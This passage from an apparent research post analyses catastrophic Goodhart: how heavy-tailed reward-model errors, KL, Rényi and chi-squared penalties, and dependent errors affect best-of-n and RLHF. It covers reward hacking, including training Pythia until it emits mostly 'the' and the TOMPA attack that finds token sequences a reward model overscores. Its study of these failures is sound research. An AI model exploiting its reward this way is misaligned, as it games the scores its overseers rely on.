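Grading scores on a curve would not prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose V is normal, the error is t₃, and the hospital curves its scores so that they follow a standard normal distribution exactly. The new error, which is the graded score minus V, then has a light tail as well. But the same rules still rank highest, so their average value still falls back to 0 as selection becomes stricter. The theorem on light-tailed errors doesn't apply because the new error depends on V. The curve squeezes high scores together, so a rule with a true value of 6 typically gets a grade of about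 2.5, an error of −3.5. Very good rules nearly always have negative errors on this scale.

The original units can mislead too. Suppose the simulator is wrong by a *factor*, so that U = V × F, where V and F are independent lognormals whose logarithms are standard normal. Here U − V has a heavier tail than V, and the two tails satisfy every condition for catastrophic Goodhart except independence. Yet a rule that scores 400 has a median true value of 20, and one that scores 10,000 has a median of 100. Most of each score is error, but the true value still grows roughly as the square root of the score. This happens because ln U = ln V + ln F is a sum of two independent normals with equal spread, so each contributes half of a high total on average.

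So the tail of the error predicts the result of selection only on a scale where score and value share units and the error is independent of the value. Some scores may have no such scale. One can still calculate the error U − V for them, but its tail alone doesn't determine the result of selection.

### Clipping

The invariance covers choices that depend only on rank. Training that maximises an average score also depends on the size of each score, so changing the scale changes the training objective. Clipping replaces every score beyond some limit with the limit itself, which also changes the ranking by turning the highest scores into ties.

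Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that bounding a reward can itself misspecify it. They describe clipping as workable when the reward didn't exactly match the real goal in the first place. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly use changes in the game score as rewards and clip them to between −1 and 1. An agent trained this way can't distinguish a gain of 10 points from a gain of 400, but that does little harm if the points were only a rough guide to playing well.

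Their example of the opposite case is a stock-trading agent. The owner wants profit, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Suppose one strategy earns $1 every day, while another earns $2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $500 on the other. The second loses about $3 a day on average. If the owner clips daily rewards at plus and minus $5, the second strategy appears to earn $1.93 a day and beats the first. On the bad day, the clipped reward is −5 and the true result is −500, so the error is +495. Clipping moves the heavy tail from the score to the error, which is the cancellation that the footnote describes as unusual.

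The hospital faces the same decision. Suppose it clips all scores at 4. About 190 of the 10,000 rules then tie for first place, and it picks one of them at random. The expected true value of its choice depends on which of the two swapped cases it is in:

| How the hospital chooses | Normal value, t₃ error | t₃ value, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of 10,000 scores | 0.2 | about 30 |
| Clip at 4, then pick among the ties | 0.8 | about 5 |

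Clipping makes the choice about four or five times better in one case and about six times worse in the other. The scores are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't use them to decide whether to clip.

### Heavy-tailed value at a search engine

A/B tests at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, seem to be a real example of the right-hand column. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to its website to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the old version. The measured difference is the score U, and the true effect on all users is V. If the test runs correctly, X is sampling noise. For averages over millions of users, this noise is almost exactly normal, and its size can be estimated from the variation between users.

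Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, use Bing's experiments to study how large A/B tests should be. Their preliminary draft from May 2018, *A/B Testing*, contains detailed estimates, which may differ from those in the published article. The draft covers 1,466 experiments with an average of about 19 million users each. Its main metric is the success rate, the proportion of a user's queries that led to what the user was looking for, and it gives effects as percentage changes in that rate.

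Most of the changes did almost nothing. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%, compared with 0.085% for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation (0.063%). The largest measured effect was a gain of 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations from the mean and over 50 times the typical standard error. People at the company value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

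Because the noise distribution is known, one can in principle subtract the noise's contribution and recover the distribution of true effects. Azevedo and colleagues note in a footnote that this would be impossible if the noise distribution were unknown, unless one had more data or further assumptions, which is the same point as the swap argument. For their estimate, they assumed that true effects follow a Student's t distribution and chose the centre, scale and tail exponent that fitted best. The tail exponent for the success rate was 1.15, which makes the variance infinite and the mean only just finite. Three other short-run metrics had exponents between 0.84 and 1.32.

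The advice on experiment size depends on whether the exponent is above or below 3, for which the draft has a neat informal argument. In a test with n users, the standard error is σ/√n, where σ measures the variation between users. Suppose that a firm adopts only changes that measure at least 5 standard errors above the mean. It will then catch nearly all changes whose true effects are above 7 standard errors. If true effects δ have tail exponent a, the total gain from changes that good is proportional to

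∫ δ × δ^(−(a+1)) dδ, taken from 7σ/√n upwards, which is proportional to n^((a−1)/2)

At a = 3, the gain is proportional to n. With a lower exponent, each extra user adds less than the last from the start, so the firm should spread its users over as many ideas as it can. The firm does better to run a few large tests on selected ideas when the exponent is higher, because the first few users add almost nothing and returns increase for a while.

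For a = 1.15, the gain grows only as n^0.075. By this formula, a test with a twentieth of the users would keep about 80% of the value. The draft's fuller calculation gives 75% for a test on 1 million users instead of 20 million. By the draft's estimate, testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would also raise the gains by about 18%, if the extra ideas are as good as the current ones.

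Outliers also deserve more trust when value is heavy-tailed. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, use a tail exponent of 1.31, which they describe as close to their main estimate. Under that model, the firm should discount small measured effects heavily, because typical changes do so little that most of what it measures is luck. It should hardly discount outliers. If adopting a change costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain, the firm should adopt it only when the measured effect is at least 2.4 standard errors. Multiplying that cost by five raises the threshold only to 3.6.

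The conclusion depends on the error being normal. Azevedo and colleagues warn in their 2018 draft that faults in the experiments could produce a few large outliers and make normally distributed true effects look heavy-tailed. For instance, a change that slows the site down may make clicks easier to record and so seem to increase engagement. They dropped every experiment with signs of such problems, but the effect of any fault that left no sign would still count as value. Their 2019 overview describes a method from other researchers that splits each experiment's users at random into two groups and uses the effect in one to predict the effect in the other. This provides a second measurement with fresh sampling noise, but it would not expose a recording fault that affects both groups.

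The success rate may also not be the right measure of true value. Bing's engineers care more about long-run engagement, but they use the success rate because long-run metrics hardly move in a test. The estimated exponents for the two long-run metrics in the draft are about 4, but the measured effects vary no more than they would from sampling noise alone, so we can learn little from those estimates. If long-run engagement is the goal, the success rate is itself a score, and these experiments can't show how heavy-tailed the success rate's error is.

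## How best-of-n selection and KL penalties respond to heavy tails

So far the hospital has only chosen among candidates from an unchanging program. Developers of language models usually also train the model on the score, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. When the score comes from a reward model, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose the hospital's program is a language model that writes triage rules, and its vendor similarly trains it to write rules that do well in the simulator.

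The model's distribution of outputs before this training is the base policy π₀, and training produces a new policy π. To keep the two close, developers subtract a penalty and look for the policy that maximises

E_π[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the *trained* model writes. A model that stopped writing half of its rules and wrote the others twice as often would have a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The KL penalty subtracts β units of score for each nat. Developers hope that a policy close to the base policy will keep writing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

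Because the KL penalty averages a logarithm, it can stay small even when training makes a rare output much more common. If training makes a rare kind of rule ten million times as common, but the model still writes it only once in 100 attempts, the logarithm of that increase is about 16 and the rule adds only 0.16 nats to the penalty.

### A large gain for almost no penalty

The table compares two distributions of scores under the base policy. In both cases, the new policy writes extremely high-scoring rules more often and otherwise behaves as before.

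| Scores under the base policy | Outputs that the new policy favours | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, P(U > x) = x⁻³ | 1% score above 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Pareto, P(U > x) = x⁻³ | 0.001% score above 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, P(U > x) = e^(−x) | 1% score above 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Exponential, P(U > x) = e^(−x) | 0.001% score above 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

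In the first row, scores above 1,000 average 1,500 and have a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the base policy. Raising that probability to 0.01 adds 15 to the average score. The KL penalty is 0.01 × ln(10⁷) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or 0.15 nats. The rules in the second row score a thousand times higher, so the model needs to write them only a thousandth as often for the same gain. They are far rarer under the base policy, but the logarithm rises only from 16 to 30, so the penalty falls by a factor of about 500. A person reading the model's output would see one of these in every 100,000 rules.

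With exponential scores, a policy can't raise the average with less KL divergence by aiming for higher scores less often. The logarithm of a score's rarity grows in proportion to the score, which cancels the benefit of needing it less often. Raising the average by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats, compared with at least 50 if scores are standard normal.

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues generalises the Pareto rows. If the scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, some policy has an average score above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number. To construct it, give probability c/t to scores above t. This adds at least about c to the average, at a cost of at most about

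(c/t) × ln(1 / P(U > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

Theorem 2 covers light tails. With a limited KL divergence, the average score is also limited, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does. One can see the first part from a standard inequality that holds for every μ > 0:

μ × E_π[U] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[e^(μU)]

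The inequality gives a bound when the score is light-tailed, because the last term is then finite for some μ. For a heavy-tailed score, the term is infinite for every μ, so the inequality gives no bound.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can't set the probability of a complete answer directly. Theorem 3 shows that this doesn't prevent the problem. The reweighted distribution over complete answers determines the probability of each next token given the text so far, and a model with those token probabilities reproduces the whole distribution. Its KL divergence over complete answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, so if the total is small, the penalty is small whether it is computed over complete answers or token by token. The theorem assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, which is true of ordinary RLHF.

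Real scores have a maximum, so the penalty can't shrink all the way to zero, but it can still be small if the maximum is high. If the Pareto scores stopped at 1,000,000, the policy in the first row would still gain almost 15 for 0.15 nats.

### Whether the extra score is worth anything

Theorems 1 and 3 are about the tail of the *score* under the base policy. They don't involve value or error, and they don't assume independence. The score's tail determines whether the penalty restrains the optimiser, but whether the extra score is worth having depends on whether the tail comes from value or error.

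The earlier pair of cases with identical scores shows this. In each case, one of value and error is normal and the other is t₃, and the two cases swap which is which. The score U has a tail close to x⁻³ in both, so 0.15 nats again adds about 15 to the average score. When the value V has the heavy tail, nearly all of that 15 is true value, and the hospital should want a weak penalty. When the error has the heavy tail, the average true value rises by about 0.00003.

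Corollary 1 covers the bad case, in which V is light-tailed but the error makes U heavy-tailed. There are then policies whose KL divergence goes to zero and whose average score goes to infinity, while their average true value approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. The bound on true value follows from applying Theorem 2 to V. If V also has a heavy left tail, Theorem 1 applied to −V shows that a policy can lower the average true value arbitrarily far with almost no KL divergence.

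Theorem 4 is the favourable result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the average true value under the best policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. There is a short way to see why. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), and

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β)

When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy gains as much true value as it would from training on V directly with the same β. For example, if both are standard normal and β is 0.1, the means of V and X each rise by 10.

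The theorem as printed assumes only light tails, which is slightly too weak. With the exponential scores in the table, raising the mean score by one point never adds more than one nat of KL divergence. When β is below 1, raising the score further therefore always increases the penalized objective, and no best policy exists. The argument works for tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of the normal distribution.

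### Whether training would find these policies

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 shows only that certain policies exist, which doesn't mean that training will find them. They describe the low-KL policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others. With a fixed β, they think it is more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow very large, which might let true value grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at or below a set level, which developers often do by adjusting β during training.

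A calculation supports the distinction for a standard normal V and an independent error with the Pareto tail x⁻³ cut off at 1,000.

With β fixed at 1, the best policy has an average error of about 999, because nearly all its outputs have errors close to the maximum. But its average true value still rises by 1, as much as it would with an accurate score. The KL divergence is about 26 nats.

If the developer instead caps the KL divergence at 1 nat, nearly 6% of outputs from the policy with the highest average score have errors close to the maximum. The average score rises by about 54, but the average true value rises by only 0.02. Under the same cap, an accurate score would have raised the average true value by 1.4. Satisfying the cap requires a β of about 51, which is so high that the policy barely favors outputs with higher V.

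Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an informal model of an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severely. Under a cap, the AI can raise its score by exploiting the reward more severely, but it must then do so less often or give lower-quality answers. They argue that once the score is large, lowering quality sacrifices less than exploiting the reward less often.

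They also tried to produce the effect in training. They treated the scores of a reward model based on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B on the sum with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusting β to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later its answers consisted largely of that word, and the score passed 10⁹. They chose the error to produce this effect, and they note that the outcome depends on the training settings, since clipping the reward would have prevented it. The experiment shows that training can find such a policy when the exploit is simple and the model can reach it gradually.

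### Best-of-n cannot favour any output by more than a factor of n

Best-of-n selection also changes the distribution of outputs, but it would need a very large n to produce the policies in the table. Each of the n draws has the base policy's chance of being a particular output, so selection can make that output at most n times as likely. The first policy makes some rules 10⁷ times as likely, and the second makes some 10¹³ times as likely.

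Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the tail of the score. For n = 10,000, that bound is 8.2 nats, and with Pareto scores the selected sample has an average score of about 29. Theorem 1's method reaches half that average score with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

Zhang and colleagues show that the expected best of n scores from a sub-Weibull distribution grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ allows a heavier tail, and that Weibull scores attain this rate. If P(U > x) = e^(−√x), for instance, θ is 1/2 and the best of 10,000 scores averages 97. Their bound gives 339, about 3.5 times as much, which is reasonable for a general result. Power laws and the lognormal fall outside the family because their tails are heavier than those of every sub-Weibull distribution. With the Pareto scores above, the best score grows like n^(1/3), which eventually exceeds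 any power of ln n.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this bound that best-of-n does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart under sub-Weibull rewards. That is true of the score, but catastrophic Goodhart is about true value, and the bound does not limit how much of that is lost. Suppose V is standard normal and the independent error has the tail e^(−√x). As n goes from 100 to 10,000, the winner's average score rises from about 29 to about 97, while its average true value falls from about 0.12 to about 0.06. As n grows further, average true value returns to its starting level of 0, as the theorem on hard selection predicts, even though the score grows only as (ln n)².

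How soon the loss appears depends on the distributions, as Kwa and colleagues found by simulation. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and drew it from a normal or a t₁₀ distribution. The independent errors had a standard deviation of 1 where one exists. They ran best-of-n 100 times for each n, up to 65,536:

| Error | What happened to V as n grew |
|---|---|
| Normal | rose throughout |
| Lognormal, t₃ or t₅ | in five of six combinations, rose until n was roughly 100 to 1,000, then declined |
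| t₅, with V from t₁₀ | peaked only around n = 100,000, at the very edge of the simulated range |
| Lévy (a power law with a = 1/2) | never rose clearly above zero |

A developer who stopped at n = 16 would have had little warning in most of the heavy-tailed cases.

### Rényi penalties

Best-of-n is hard to exploit because it limits the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). A penalty can discourage large ratios too, if it charges for them more steeply than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

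D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln E_π[(π/π₀)^(α−1)]

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α rises. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over the policy's outputs. For the Pareto policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, the average ratio is about 100,000, so the order-2 divergence is 11.5 nats. The more extreme policy, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, has a larger order-2 divergence of 18.4 nats.

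Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a limit on this divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow a policy that produces only top-scoring outputs, the best policy multiplies the base probability of an output with score U by a factor proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) if U is above a threshold t, and by zero otherwise. At α = 2, the factor grows linearly above t. If t is 5, the factor for an output scoring 20 is three times the factor for one scoring 10. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. This slower growth above t is what limits extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at t, but the truncation removes low scores.

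Their Theorem 5.2 guarantees that, for sub-Weibull rewards, any policy within a given Rényi divergence of the base policy can raise the average score by only a finite amount, of order D_α^(1/θ) when the divergence is large. The constants are so large that the bound is of little use for estimating the size of the rise. For θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the formula allows a rise of about 335 times the reward's scale even when the divergence is zero and the policy hasn't changed.

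A limit on Rényi divergence can also bound the rise in average score when scores follow a power law. At order 2, the rise is at most the standard deviation of the score times √(e^(D₂) − 1), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The Pareto scores have a standard deviation of 0.87, so a rise of 15 needs at least 5.7 nats of order-2 divergence. For a general order α, the bound requires the score to have a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). With a tail exponent of 3, this holds for any α above 1.5.

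These guarantees also concern the score, and a Rényi limit can still be too generous for true value. Take V standard normal and an independent t₃ error once more, with the best order-2 policy for two limits:

| Limit on order-2 divergence | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 nats | about 6 | about 0.8 |
| 10.3 nats | about 60 | about 0.1 |

Relaxing the limit multiplies the score by ten and removes most of the gain in true value. The Rényi penalty caps the score, but the developer still has to choose a limit tight enough to preserve that gain.

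### Two training experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the score, and a stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for true value. To make the score heavy-tailed, they raised its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. They compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, always with β = 1, for up to 1,500 training steps. They evaluated every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts.

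With the heavy-tailed scores and the KL penalty, the score generally kept rising while the stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, that rating rose and levelled off. In a second version of the experiment, which added noise with a Weibull tail to the score, the ratings also levelled off without collapsing.

The results fit the theory, but every run used β = 1, and the same β gives a stronger penalty at order 10 than at order 1 because Rényi divergence grows with its order. Raising the scores to a power also makes the penalty smaller relative to the score. A response 3 standard deviations above average receives 3⁸ = 6,561 points instead of 3, so subtracting one point per nat has a negligible effect. A KL penalty with a much larger β might have prevented the collapse. The noise version doesn't rule this out, because the runs it describes use orders 2, 4, 6,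 8 and 10, with no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages zero for every response, so the model has no lasting error to learn to exploit.

The check that the transformed scores were heavy-tailed has a smaller problem. It uses the average of e^(tU) at t = −0.4, which rose from 1.8 to 5.8 million under the eighth power. Because t is negative, very low scores dominate this average, so it measures the left tail. The transformation stretches both tails, but only the right one matters for Theorem 1.

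In the other experiment, the model generated the extreme scores itself. The experiment used TOMPA, an attack that searches for token sequences that a reward model scores abnormally high. The attacking model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1. Zhang and colleagues passed the attacker's token numbers directly to the target, without the prompt, so each number stood for whichever token it matched in the target's vocabulary. They trained on 5,000 prompts with eight attempts at each, and used a third model's ratings of the decoded text as a stand-in for true value.

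Under the KL penalty, the target's reward had a heavier right tail and kept rising, while the third model's rating rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the reward and the rating tended to rise together, and the rating levelled off. This test is closer to a real failure than an artificial power transformation is, because the extreme rewards come from flaws in an actual reward model. But β was again 1 throughout, and the third model, also a reward model, judged answers without their questions. The experiment gives stronger evidence that Rényi penalties restrain this kind of exploitation than that they preserve useful answers.

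### Chi-squared penalties and a bound on the error

A chi-squared penalty is based on the average ratio E_π[π/π₀], without the logarithm that the KL penalty uses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* for training on a fixed set of human preferences, because of how a reward model's error carries over to a new policy.

Suppose the reward model is accurate on the base policy's outputs, in the sense that its mean squared error there is small. A new policy may write other outputs, on which the error is larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

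E_π[|X|] ≤ √(E_π[π/π₀]) × √(E_π₀[X²])

If the average ratio is 4, the average size of the error is at most twice its root-mean-square size under the base policy. Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences in reward between two answers, because preference data don't measure absolute levels. Since any part of the score that can't be error must be value, this inequality protects true value, which a cap on the score doesn't do. With the penalty, the optimiser maximises a cautious estimate of true value, an approach that reinforcement learning statisticians call pessimism.

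The protection needs a finite mean squared error and a modest average ratio. In the example with a limit of 10.3 nats, the average ratio is about 29,000, so the inequality allows an average error 170 times the usual size. That bound is too loose to help, which is consistent with the small true value found in that example.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, slightly changes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of π/π₀, the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original one. χPO uses the sum of that logarithm and the ratio itself, which combines a KL penalty with a chi-squared one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty's weight β is 0.1, a KL penalty alone can let an output become about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely. With the chi-squared term,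 the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

The χPO paper compares the method with DPO using an example with four possible answers. The base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The fourth answer, given the rest of the time, is also worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then mistake the worthless rare answer for the best one. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives that answer 96% of the time, and the average true value falls from 0.25 under the base policy to 0.02. With the same mistaken rewards, χPO gives the safe answer more than 99% of the time and averages 0.50.

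DPO does much better here with β = 0.14, averaging 0.47, so for this n the main advantage of χPO is that it tolerates a badly chosen β. The paper's general claim is about how fast the shortfall shrinks with more data. The amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, while the amount DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could adopt.

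These guarantees assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, and the bound on the shortfall contains a factor of e^(2R). Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the standard model of human preferences, in which the odds of preferring one answer to another grow exponentially with the difference in reward. The factor is about 7 when R = 1, but nearly 500 million when R = 10. If the range were wide enough for the reward to be effectively heavy-tailed, the guarantee would therefore be meaningless without an impossibly large amount of data.

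## What changes when the error depends on the true value

The theorems on hard selection predict its outcome by comparing the tail of the error with the tail of the true value, which works only because the two are independent. Without independence, a heavy-tailed error may do no harm. Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the error is X = V³. Then X is heavy-tailed, and V and X meet every condition for catastrophic Goodhart except independence. But the score V + V³ rises whenever V does, so the candidate with the highest score is always the best one. Without independence, selection can also do serious damage even when every tail is light.

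### Normal errors that make selection harmful

Let V and X be jointly normal with mean 0. V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The score U then has variance 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and its covariance with V is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. For jointly normal quantities, the expected value at a given score is the covariance divided by the score's variance, times the score:

E[V | U = u] = −0.25u

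Expected true value falls as the score rises, at every score level, so stricter selection lowers it without limit. The top-scoring rule among the hospital's 10,000 triage rules would score about 5.4 and have an average true value of −1.4, while a rule picked at random averages 0. This could happen if the simulator gave high scores mainly for sending patients home early and the best rules kept more patients in the hospital.

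The hospital could easily catch this failure. Score and value have a correlation of −0.35 across all the rules, so a trial of 100 random rules would probably reveal it. When score and value are jointly normal, their relation is a straight line, so a score can't look good at first and fail later.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the general normal case. At a high threshold t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t × (Var V + Cov) / (Var V + Var X + 2 Cov)

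where Cov is the covariance of V and X. They conclude that when value and error are both light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's law, and expected value still grows without limit. But their lemma assumes that V has a larger variance than X. The abstract and the summary table leave this condition out, and the −0.25u example violates it.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than it needs to be. The denominator is the variance of U, which is positive, so the sign depends only on Var V + Cov. The covariance can't be below minus the product of the two standard deviations. If V has the larger variance, that product is smaller than Var V, so the sum is positive. But the condition also excludes harmless cases, such as an independent error with variance 4, where a score of 10 still means an expected value of 2.

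Majka and El-Mhamdi add that a negative covariance improves the expected value at a given threshold. For example, suppose the error X has variance 0.25. A rule that scores 10 has an expected value of 8 if the error is independent and 13.3 if the covariance is −0.4, because good rules then tend to score below their true value. But a hospital that picks the top-scoring rule out of 10,000 gets an average value of about 3.4 in both cases. The negative covariance also narrows the spread of scores, so fewer rules reach a given high score.

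### Errors that average zero

The simulator in the −0.25u example is biased because it overrates bad rules and underrates good ones. Selection may be unsafe even with an unbiased simulator, whose errors average zero among rules of any given true value.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. The true value V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for candidates with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. If the error were normal and independent of V, expected value would grow without limit as the score rose. But here a candidate that scores 20 almost certainly has V between −1 and 1, because an error of 19 is far more likely than a true value of 20. So expected value can't rise above 1.

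The limit is 1, not 0 as the footnote states. A candidate worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass than a candidate worth 0, and the normal tail falls so steeply at high thresholds that this small difference determines who passes. The average is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at a threshold of 100. The limit would be 0 if the error had variance 4/(1 + V²), which is largest for candidates worth 0.

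An unbiased simulator can even leave the hospital worse off than choosing a rule at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* asks readers to construct such a case, which doesn't require heavy tails. Suppose half of the rules are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for good rules and 2 for bad ones.

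| Threshold | Good rules that pass | Bad rules that pass | Average V of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.13% | −0.95 |

Good rules score higher on average, but bad rules' scores are more spread out, so the advantage shifts from good rules to bad ones as the threshold rises. A hospital that tested this score at a low threshold would find that it worked.

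Expected value can still fall without limit when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value V, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 shows. They let −V be exponential with mean 1, so the best candidates are worth 0 and the average is −1. The error has a power-law right tail with exponent 3 + 1/(1 − V), which is 4 for the best candidates and approaches 3 as V gets worse. A lump of probability at one negative error brings the mean to zero.

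Candidates worth −9, whose error has exponent 3.1, are about 8,100 times rarer than candidates worth 0. But their chance of an error above x is larger by a factor that grows like x^0.9, which makes up for their rarity once x is roughly 22,000 times the scale of the error. At still higher thresholds, even worse candidates predominate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude more generally that hard selection pushes V towards whichever values have the thickest error tail.

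The typical V falls extremely slowly in this example. A rough calculation puts it near 1 − √(ln t), where t is the threshold in multiples of the error's scale. At t = 1,000,000, a threshold that fewer than one candidate in 10²⁰ would pass, the typical V is only about −3. The good and bad rules with normal errors cause damage at much lower thresholds.

### A lighter tail that makes value fall faster

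Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a case in which the error has a power-law tail and a *lighter* tail leads to a faster fall. V is exponential with mean 1, so the worst possible value is 0. The error is always at least η, and above that level

P(X > x | V) = e^(−V((x/η)^a − 1))

Candidates with a V near 0 have errors that shrink very slowly. Averaging over all candidates gives a Pareto tail, P(X > x) = (η/x)^a. (The paper gives the density exponent instead.)

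Multiplying this probability by the density of V, which is e^(−V), gives e^(−V(x/η)^a). Among candidates with errors above x, V is therefore still exponential, but with mean (η/x)^a. At a very high threshold t, nearly every candidate that passes does so because of its error, so the expected V among those that pass is about (η/t)^a. This falls to 0, the minimum, as t rises. If V and X had the same distributions but were independent, expected V would instead return to 1, its mean without selection.

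Since a larger a means a lighter tail, (η/t)^a shrinks faster when the tail is lighter. The summary table in the paper accordingly describes Goodhart's law as worsening with the lightness of the tail. But the formula holds only when t is large enough for errors to dominate. Direct calculation with η = 1 gives these averages:

| Threshold | Expected V, a = 2 | Expected V, a = 4 (lighter tail) |
|---|---|---|
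| 10 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

The lighter tail is much better at a threshold of 10, where more than half of the candidates that pass still do so because of their true value. It becomes worse only above a threshold of about 23, where both averages are already near 0.002. The result is therefore correct in the limit, but it is not a reason to prefer heavy-tailed errors. It is also specific to this form of dependence. If the value is V and the error is V³, the value is again light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, but selection works perfectly.

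### Overoptimisation in practice

The error can easily depend on the true value when one process produces both the score and the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has already shown. The candidates are 100,000 settings for how quickly the program adjusts its recommendations. The score and the true value measure the user's satisfaction by the same formula, but the score underestimates how strongly habit shifts the user's tastes. Across all settings, the two have a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest score has a score of 61,099 but a true value of 986, while the best setting has a true value of 56,539. The error looks heavy-tailed in this simulation, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as strong evidence about real systems.

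The classic evidence from language models came earlier, in 2023. As Kwa and colleagues recount, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered performance on the true objective. They called this effect overoptimisation.

This result puzzled Kwa and colleagues, because the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value should do no lasting harm. They think the discrepancy arises because the error depends on the true value. A policy may raise the error by producing features that people dislike, so outputs with large errors also tend to have low true value. They suggest building reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences.

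They also mention two rival explanations. A stronger search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or the errors of OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and his co-authors used, might have heavier tails than those of the open models.

Best-of-n can also select worse rules as n grows when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Let V be standard normal for every rule. Suppose the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 1 for 999 rules in 1,000 and 10 for the remaining one, whatever their true values. This error is light-tailed because it is a mixture of two normals. Yet the winner's average true value falls from about 1.7 at n = 100 to about 0.3 at n = 10,000, because the larger sample usually contains several rules with the larger standard deviation. Expected value eventually recovers, but only at scores that no realistic sample would reach.

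Training with a KL penalty differs from best-of-n. If the error is independent of the true value, weakening the penalty always raises the best policy's expected true value. A decline seen in training is therefore stronger evidence that the error depends on the true value than a decline seen in best-of-n.

### Correct and incorrect answers

The error's dependence on true value is easier to study in problems with checkable answers, because true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between correct and incorrect answers. If a model answers correctly with probability p, n attempts contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when a correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

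Suppose the scores are normal in each group, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect answers. Moving from one attempt to two helps if correct answers have the higher mean. When n is very large, the group with the larger standard deviation nearly always wins. That gives four patterns:

| | Correct answers vary more | Incorrect answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
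| **Correct answers have the higher mean** | accuracy rises towards 1 | accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 |
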